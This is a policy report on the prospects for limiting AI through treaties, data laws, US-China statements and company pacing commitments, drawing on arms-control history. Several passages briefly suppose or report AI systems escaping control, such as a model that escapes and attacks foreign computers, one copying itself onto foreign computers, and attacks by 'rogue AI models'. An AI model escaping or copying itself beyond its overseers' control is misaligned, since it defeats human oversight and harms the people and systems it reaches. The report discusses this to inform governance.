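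The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the selection problem in 2016. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, and matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, a country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

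Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Two countries might look identical in the data while one secretly plans to keep the option of building a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this problem and found that only a very strong hidden difference would reverse their finding. CSIS calls their estimate the most credible statistical one so far but does not think it proves cause and effect.

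Comparing members with non-members can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If a country stays out of the NPT but decides not to build a bomb because its neighbour has joined, the treaty has worked, but the country's restraint makes the difference between members and non-members look smaller.

Historians can date only the treaty violations that someone discovered. If a few states have cheated for decades without anyone finding out, the typical delay before detection is longer than in the known cases.

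### Which technologies states manage to limit

Some weapons are more likely to get treaties than others, so Vaynman and Volpe looked at weapons with and without agreements. They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons, and split some into separate periods when the technology changed, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests to AI.

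| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart, narrow use** | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| **Easy to tell apart, wide use** | 16 | 16, of which 3 imposed on defeated powers | Warships |
| **Hard to tell apart, narrow use** | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| **Hard to tell apart, wide use** | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons (no agreement) |

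They call the last group the "dead zone" because inspectors would need to see so much that they would learn too many unrelated secrets. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the 1960s American analysts could see Soviet rocket sites but struggled to tell missiles from space launchers, because both used the same boosters and similar launch pads. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze that required inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet military then began putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. By the 1970s the United States no longer needed inspectors to tell them apart, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

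The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian.

These histories are more convincing than the counts. The table includes agreements whether or not anyone kept them, and the dead zone has only five episodes. One of the five is motor vehicles, which few governments have wanted to ban. Vaynman and Volpe also had to make some close judgments. They give biological and chemical technology the same scores for recent decades. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is rare in armed forces and common in civilian industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry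 with nuclear technology, among the technologies that states can limit with intrusive inspections. No one could have predicted from the scores alone that only the chemical weapons treaty would get inspectors.

### Arms control and AGI

In the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, the editors write that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Vaynman and Volpe make this case in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AI is deep in the dead zone. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could tolerate the IAEA. An inspector checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces plan to use it. They conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work.

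Under one proposal, leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware or marking it with a digital watermark. Members would share military AI only with allies that adopted these standards. As with missile silos, the difference would come from deliberate choices. This might make some AI weapons easier to limit later, but it would not restrain a race to AGI or address a civilian system that escaped control.

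Vaynman and Volpe's evidence also fits some AI treaties better than others. Their study of 24 technologies left out anything that is only a component of a weapon or improves one, such as microprocessors or electricity, because states gain little from limiting these and so rarely try. In a later chapter, they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. Their data therefore include no direct precedent for limiting AI or the chips it runs on. A ban on all training runs above a certain size would avoid having to tell military from civilian uses, because it would cover both. But inspectors could still learn secrets, since the same data centre may serve banks and the army.

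Another disagreement is about chips. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks the choke points that would let one power control it, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export restrictions. MIRI's draft treaty depends on such choke points in chip production. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that one country's restrictions let chips through, but weaker evidence about an agreement that China had joined and was helping to enforce.

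Some arms control treaties have survived serious violations, so defenders of arms control can argue that a treaty does not need to prevent every violation. The Biological Weapons Convention survived an enormous secret Soviet programme, and the NPT survived the nuclear programmes of Iraq and North Korea. Kuhn (2022) writes that little is known about what makes arms control institutions resilient. But in each of these cases, the other members could tolerate the cheating. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet biological attack, and a few nuclear bombs did not let North Korea dominate other countries. Scher and colleagues argue that the world might not be able to tolerate even one violation of a ban on superintelligence.

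Detection lags like those for Iraq and the Soviet Union would be far too long for such a ban, but the Soviet Union was cheating on a treaty with no inspections, and Iraq on one with inspections only of declared sites. When inspectors could go where they wanted in Iraq after 1991, or take samples in North Korea in 1992, they found serious discrepancies within months. Iraq accepted such inspections only because it had lost a war, and North Korea threatened to leave the NPT when the IAEA asked to see two more sites.

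## What states have done about data

No treaty commits the United States and China to limit the data they or their companies collect. The nearest equivalent, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, sets rules for personal data, but neither country has joined it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from national laws, which governments pass, keep or loosen without any promise from a rival.

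### The fear of falling behind on data

Businesses and politicians often argue that strict privacy or copyright laws put a country at a disadvantage to rivals without them. OpenAI (2025) made this argument in a submission to the White House that March. It said that China benefits from "copyright arbitrage", because developers in democracies must obey limits on training AI with copyrighted works, while Chinese developers probably ignore them. If Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies lost theirs, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It objected to European Union law, which lets copyright owners refuse to have their works mined for data, and to a similar plan that Britain was considering. It also asked Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American AI firms.

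OpenAI had an obvious interest, since authors and newspapers were suing it for training on their work. But *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025), a law professor's submission to the same consultation, also called for the government to be ready to act if courts ruled against such training.

China has its own limits on AI training data, although OpenAI's argument assumes it has none. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. China also has a comprehensive national privacy law, which the United States lacks. OpenAI may still be right that Chinese authorities won't enforce these rules on behalf of American publishers.

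A copyright limit might only make companies pay for data, though OpenAI treats it as if it would take the data away. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and it remained one of the leading AI developers.

### When a limit pays whatever rivals do

A country doesn't need an agreement to limit data collection if the limit is worth having on its own. Suppose the limit brings it a domestic benefit *b*, such as privacy for its citizens or income for its writers. If only one of two rivals limits collection, it loses *L* in competition and the other gains *L*. If its rival doesn't limit collection, a country gets *b* − *L* by limiting and 0 by not limiting. If its rival does, it gets *b* by limiting and *L* by not limiting. In both cases, limiting is better when *b* is larger than *L*.

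Let *b* be 5.

| Competitive loss *L* | Both limit | One limits | Neither limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 5 each | 2 for the country that limits, 3 for the other | 0 each |
| **8** | 5 each | −3 for the country that limits, 8 for the other | 0 each |

When *L* is 3, a country can pass the law without a treaty, inspectors or any trust in its rival, but when *L* is 8, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

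OpenAI argues that, for copyright, *L* is enormous and *b* is small. It says that China probably already has all the same data, so American limits would do little to protect the owners. But those owners would still gain if American companies had to pay them.

The competitive loss also depends on the kind of data. A law that stops the police from buying citizens' location records would put a country at almost no disadvantage in an AI race, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject it. The disadvantage could be much greater if a law kept hospitals from using patient records to train medical AI.

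### Why states can't easily check or undo data collection

Where *L* is larger than *b*, states would need an agreement they could check. Data is much easier to hide than a warship. A file with 1,000 characters on each of China's 1.4 billion people would be about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. An inspector could watch an official delete one copy but couldn't prove that no other copy existed.

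Even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to find out where data is. Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China in September 2021. TikTok told the regulator that it did not store the data on Chinese servers, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there in February. The regulator fined TikTok €530 million, and TikTok said it had deleted the data. TikTok reported the problem itself, but a government hiding its own data collection would have no reason to do so.

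Late discovery is also less useful than it is with weapons. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the records of 21.5 million people from government background checks, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. A state can dismantle a missile, but the United States couldn't take back the copied records or change anyone's fingerprints. A cheater that keeps part of its gain is harder to deter, as in the repeated games described earlier. However, some data, such as the locations of soldiers' phones, loses value quickly.

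### What Europe's privacy law cost

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is a large test of unilateral restraint. It limits what companies can do with personal data, gives people rights over that data and applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) measured its effect using a global cloud-computing provider's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computation they used each month from 2015 to 2021. Ordinary company statistics don't cover either.

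A study compared how European firms changed after the GDPR with how similar American firms in the same industries changed over the same period. It estimated that, two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing 26 per cent less data and using 15 per cent less computation than they would have without it.

To estimate the cost, Demirer and colleagues modelled how firms combine data and computation. They found that firms can't easily replace one with the other. If data becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to computation, firms reduce their use of data relative to computation by only 3 to 4 per cent. The fall in storage therefore implied a large increase in the cost of data, which they put at 22 per cent on average and 28 per cent for software firms.

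The effect on total costs was much smaller, because storing data is a small part of what most firms spend. Production costs rose by 0.6 per cent in software, 0.2 per cent in services and 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. Together these increases came to €18.1 billion a year, or roughly €40 for each person in the EU. If Europeans value their extra privacy at more than that, the GDPR was worth these costs even with no similar law elsewhere. But the estimate leaves out any harm to innovation, which could matter more in competition with other countries.

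Political debate has mostly used the larger number, which sounds much worse than a rise of less than 1 per cent in production costs. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, said in a September 2025 speech that the GDPR had made data about 20 per cent more expensive for European companies than for their American competitors (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, geopolitique.eu, 2025). An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues gave the same figure.

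Neither number shows that the GDPR cost Europe the lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The study's data ends in 2021, before ChatGPT, and leaves out multinational companies, which include most of the leading AI developers. American developers also have to follow the GDPR when they handle Europeans' data. Another explanation for Europe's position is funding. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in 2024, while American ones raised $80.8 billion. The GDPR may explain part of that gap, since other researchers have found that it reduced investment in technology ventures, but Europe had less venture capital long before the law took effect in 2018.

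### What government data was worth in China

A government can also help its companies by giving them data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial recognition firms that won contracts with public security agencies. Some agencies could collect far more surveillance video than others, so their contracts gave firms access to more data. The economists compared what firms produced before and after winning data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Both kinds of contract bring a firm money and a powerful customer, so a difference in their effects is more likely to come from the data.

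Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial AI software than firms with data-scarce ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues explain why a police contract would help a firm sell to shops or banks. Using data does not use it up, so the firm can use the same video for both purposes.

This is fairly strong evidence that the state's data helped particular firms, but weaker evidence about its effect on China as a whole. The study compares Chinese firms with each other, so some of the winners' growth may have come from taking engineers or customers from other firms. Beraja and colleagues warn that demand from a surveillance state can crowd out other work, distort innovation and violate civil liberties. They also counted software products rather than measuring their quality.

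Government data is especially useful for facial recognition, because the police have video of faces that nobody else has. Large language models learn mainly from text, much of which developers in any country can download from public websites. A surveillance state's extra data would therefore probably help it more with surveillance, and perhaps with military systems that identify people, than in a race to AGI.

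### Countries with permissive copyright rules

Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to let companies copy works for analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owners' interests. Singapore passed an exception in 2021 that covers commercial data analysis. Contracts can't override it, but companies need lawful access to the works. The United States has no such statute, so its courts decide whether AI training counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

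Japan's developers had several years of clear legal protection for using copyrighted works while American companies were risking lawsuits, yet the United States took the lead in AI. This suggests that copyright matters less than OpenAI claimed, though the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law because Japan had less money and compute to spend on AI. Japan also passed its law before anyone was racing to build chatbots, so the law is poor evidence that countries loosen their rules out of fear of China.

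### The European Union's Digital Omnibus

The EU is a better test because it already had strict rules when the AI race began. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traces the proposal to the effort to make Europe more competitive that followed a 2024 report by Draghi.

The part on AI became law in July 2026. It mainly delays existing rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, which moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The part on data is still a proposal. The Commission wanted information to stop counting as personal when the company holding it could not reasonably identify the person. It also wanted to confirm that companies can train AI on personal data without asking for consent, because they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so.

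In April 2026, EU governments opposed a new article on the use of personal data to train AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position they agreed on 21 October would allow such training. Companies would rely on the existing rule on legitimate interest, and people could object to the use of their data (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The governments kept the current definition of personal data, as European data protection authorities had advised (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

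The GDPR has not changed so far. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the governments only after that. The privacy campaign group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments (*Ranking*).

The handicap argument influenced the proposal. An article in Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, says that without explicit legal recognition of this kind of training, European firms face a legal risk that foreign competitors don't. But it also says that data protection authorities already accept legitimate interest as a basis for AI work, so the change might be smaller than it sounds. Companies would have wanted less paperwork even if China had no AI industry, and the Commission promised to save them up to €5 billion by 2029. The EU has also kept most of its privacy law for eight years without a matching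 promise from the United States or China. Its governments probably wouldn't have done that if they thought every limit on data would be ruinous unless rivals adopted it too.

### Access to Europe in return for protection

The EU also has a way to get other countries to accept some of its limits. Under the GDPR, the Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which finds that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send Europeans' data there without further safeguards. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in January 2019 after adopting extra rules for data from Europe, and it recognised the EU's protections in return. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the arrangement puts countries that stay outside at a disadvantage, and the EU doesn't have to abandon its own limits to do so.

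The EU's policy has even influenced American surveillance. The EU's highest court struck down two data agreements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. In October 2022 President Joe Biden ordered the agencies to limit their collection to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a court to hear complaints. The European Commission approved a new agreement in July 2023.

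The order was a real concession from a powerful state, but a later president could withdraw it, and European officials can't inspect the National Security Agency to see whether it complies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of an American oversight board that the Commission had counted on to review the new safeguards. The EU doesn't hold its own members to the same standard, because the GDPR doesn't cover their national security work.

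Companies can spread European rules too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company must follow European rules to sell in Europe, and it adopts them worldwide if that costs less than running two versions of its product. Demirer and colleagues report that by early 2022, 157 countries had data or privacy laws. Many had followed the GDPR's example, although some of these laws are older than the GDPR.

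Training data is a weaker case for the Brussels effect because companies can separate it by region. Meta trained AI on Americans' public posts well before May 2025, when it began using Europeans' posts. To keep developers from avoiding EU copyright rules by training elsewhere, the EU's AI Act requires those that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under EU law. Its preamble says this applies wherever they did the training. Foreign militaries and developers that don't need European customers can ignore the requirement.

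### The dispute over distillation

The sharpest conflict over data between the United States and China concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and made 10,750 training examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their November 2024 paper was one of more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

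In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have made millions of requests to American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and made copying the core of their strategy.

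China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) notes that American developers build products on Chinese models, but the models it describes are open, and their makers released them for others to use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

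The agencies' account has at least one error. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. The Reuters review confirms that distillation is widespread in Chinese research and industry, but does not show that the government directs it against American models. Official Chinese documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to use American models.

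Sources also disagree about how much China has gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. American officials have a reason to emphasise copying, since the other explanation would mean that their chip restrictions had failed to stop China from innovating.

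The United States and China have never agreed on a rule about distillation, so none of this is defection from an agreement. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. To make a rule, the two governments would first have to agree on when distillation becomes theft. This question is awkward for American developers, because OpenAI told the White House that a model that learns patterns from other people's work creates something new.

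Distillation could make a race less tempting, because a country that came second could quickly share in the winner's progress. It could also make an agreement harder to verify. If the Shanghai researchers' examples were each 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the model went through them five times, the training would have taken about 10²⁰ calculations, a ten-thousandth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Building the original model took far more, but once a capable model exists, a state could improve it this way on a few chips, too few for satellites to detect.

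## What states and companies have done about AI

The United States and China have signed several joint statements on AI, which is more than they have done on data. None of these statements limits what either country may build.

### Statements that left everyone free

At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, which included the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep meeting, a promise they could keep just by attending.

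A year later President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This was closer to a rule, since a government could break it by leaving a launch decision to software. But neither country can inspect the other's command system, and neither was known to want to hand that decision to software. Downs and colleagues would call the agreement shallow, because both sides agreed to do what they would probably have done anyway.

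In September 2026 the United States hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, which produced two documents. Signatories to the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) promise, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training workers for jobs that use AI. The published text has a blank for the signatory's name, and a company could make most of the promises as easily as a government could. The compact sets no limit on AI and contains nothing an inspector could check.

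The other document, the Carolina Principles, recommends less regulation. It asks governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and to consider the cost of delaying new products. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, every G20 member endorsed it, including China and Russia, and the group's leaders were due to adopt it in December. It isn't binding, and members probably agreed more easily because none had to give anything up. But governments that follow it would find it harder to set up an international inspectorate.

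### Two accounts of the September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Just before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

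The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text that each government published.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
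| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Reporting** | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The two accounts match in substance, although the Chinese one does not use Trump's term "super intelligence". In its readout of the leaders' meeting, the Chinese government also wrote that the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but did not say how.

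Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A week later, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described what Chinese negotiators wanted from the November talks. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it said the two countries needed to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report one. A penalty for failing to report would make the channel more like a binding agreement, although it would still cover only reporting.

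Even without penalties, a state has good reason to report some incidents. Suppose an American model escapes and attacks Chinese computers, and there is a 5 per cent chance that China mistakes this for a deliberate attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A warning that removed this danger would be worth sending if the resulting embarrassment and lost secrets did less than 5 units of harm. If the model instead tried to escape but never left the laboratory, China would have nothing to misread, and the United States would gain little by reporting it. States are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that cross borders, but not early signs that they are losing control of their most advanced work.

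### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan classes the talks and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so as to prevent a war that neither side intends. She argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it doesn't restrain AI development, change the balance of power or provide any means of verification or enforcement.

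In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might involve a nuclear explosion. "AI incident" is a much less clear term than "nuclear explosion". It could cover anything from a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a model copying itself onto foreign computers, so a government could stay silent and later claim it had seen nothing worth reporting.

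Confidence-building measures can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear from the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed to both agreements. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because the two superpowers couldn't agree on inspections. A hotline between Washington and Beijing might likewise improve relations without making a limit on AI any easier to verify.

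Confidence-building measures can persuade a government that its rival isn't planning an attack. But they don't remove the fear of being cheated, because they can't show that the rival is holding back from building superintelligence when it has never promised to.

### Shenzhen and the November talks

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to set up the channel and compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

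Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that Xi said both countries should ensure AI always stays under human control.

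According to AsiaOne, Bessent described the agreement on military AI in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second rule is much looser, because it would let a general order an operation and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The other side could not easily check compliance with either rule, since a drone looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approves its targets.

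It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The phrase "next exchange" in the September texts implies an earlier meeting, and China's commerce ministry counts a discussion during September's trade talks as the first round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the next round as due and reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin on 24 November that the round was scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the round.

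Because the talks are held within trade negotiations, a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could also interrupt discussion of AI accidents. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Abiri makes a more basic criticism, that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next discussion to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a start, but a country could share its methods and still release a model that failed the tests.

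### Britain's proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

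Independent checks would go further than anything Trump and Xi have agreed, but Britain has not yet said what the checkers would look at or what would happen after a bad result. It also has to win over the G20, which has just endorsed the Carolina Principles. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could reject any text that would restrain it. The easiest way to keep both countries in the agreement would be to make the checks voluntary. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could pass such a law without other governments' consent, and they might then take its proposal more seriously.

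### Companies face the same problem

Like states, AI companies compete without anyone to enforce the rules between them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including a Chinese one, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

Anthropic had committed to pause even if its competitors carried on, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited that decision (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). A company's promise to stop alone is hard to keep for the same reason a state's is in the two-state models.

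Anthropic slowed down a little on 30 November, the same day as Burnham's announcement. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Its smaller-scale research continues.

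Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. If the fastest developer determines when dangerous AI arrives, a pause by one company matters only as far as it slows that developer. Anthropic can also recover some of the lost time through its other research.

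The delay is still evidence that a company will accept some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just faced open criticism over safety, so it may have expected a better reputation to make up for it. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on the company's word for what it would have trained without the delay, and when.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed joint restraint. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), The Next Web reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

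OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such limits on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in eight each time has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. An agreement could forbid models whose perplexity on a chosen text falls below some level.

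Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could adjust a model to predict the test text badly while leaving its other skills intact. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks rather than by predicting text. Similarly, the naval treaties of the 1920s capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, so navies competed in cruisers.

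An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would also leave out any rival that declined to join, including the Chinese developers. If its limits held back only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would have the same reason to abandon it that Anthropic had to drop its solo commitments.

### Greed, fear or disbelief

Governments have discussed AI at length but put almost no limits on it. This would be consistent with a trust dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma, or leaders not believing that AI is dangerous.

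In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which of the two dilemmas a government faces depends on its estimate of the shared risk. A government that puts the risk at 0 expects the same payoff whether both sides hold back or both race, so it would gain nothing from even a perfectly enforced treaty. In all three cases, a government would race today if it expected the other side to race, and it might attend talks about accidents, but its reaction to other events would depend on the case.

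| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | No belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The rival visibly holds back** | Holds back too | Races | Races |
| **An offer of joint limits with good inspections but no penalties** | Accepts and complies | Refuses, or signs and cheats | Refuses, or signs and cheats |
| **An offer that adds penalties larger than the gain from cheating** | Accepts | Accepts | Sees no benefit |
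| **Strong new evidence of danger** | Needs less assurance | May start to want joint restraint for its own sake | May start to see a reason for a treaty |

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a limit on AI development backed by inspections, so the most informative tests haven't happened. American chip restrictions don't help distinguish the three, because a government might want to slow its rival in all three cases.

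Trump's remarks fit disbelief or greed better than fear. If he feared only that China would cheat, he would have reason to ask for inspections, but he has said he wants AI left as it is and that the Justice Department is enough of a guardrail. Bessent has put more effort into managing accidents, so the American government may not hold a single view. China's calls for human control suggest more concern, but they also suit a country that is behind, since a general slowdown would hurt the leading country more. In the week of the G20 meeting, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology. If Chinese leaders believe this, they might see an American offer of limits as another way to keep China behind.

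A government that believed AI was dangerous but feared losing the race to build it would still take domestic precautions that barely slowed it down, such as guarding its best models against theft or preparing for an AI that escaped control. If it neglected even these, fear of a rival would be a poor explanation for its inaction.

The companies have come closer to a real test, because OpenAI has proposed joint limits and Anthropic has responded with data rather than a refusal. But a company sacrifices little by proposing a limit until that limit stops someone from training a model they had planned to train. A matching delay at OpenAI or Google, or a first limit set below what the leading developers expect to reach next year, would be better evidence that these companies are in a trust dilemma.

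New evidence of AI's dangers may already be emerging. At the G20 meeting, Henna Virkkunen, a vice president of the European Commission, spoke of a recent spate of attacks by rogue AI models and said governments would have to coordinate closely. If worse incidents follow and a government still refuses to discuss limits it could check and enforce, either it remains unconvinced of the danger or it thinks the potential gains are worth the risk.

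## Whether compliance with AI limits can be checked

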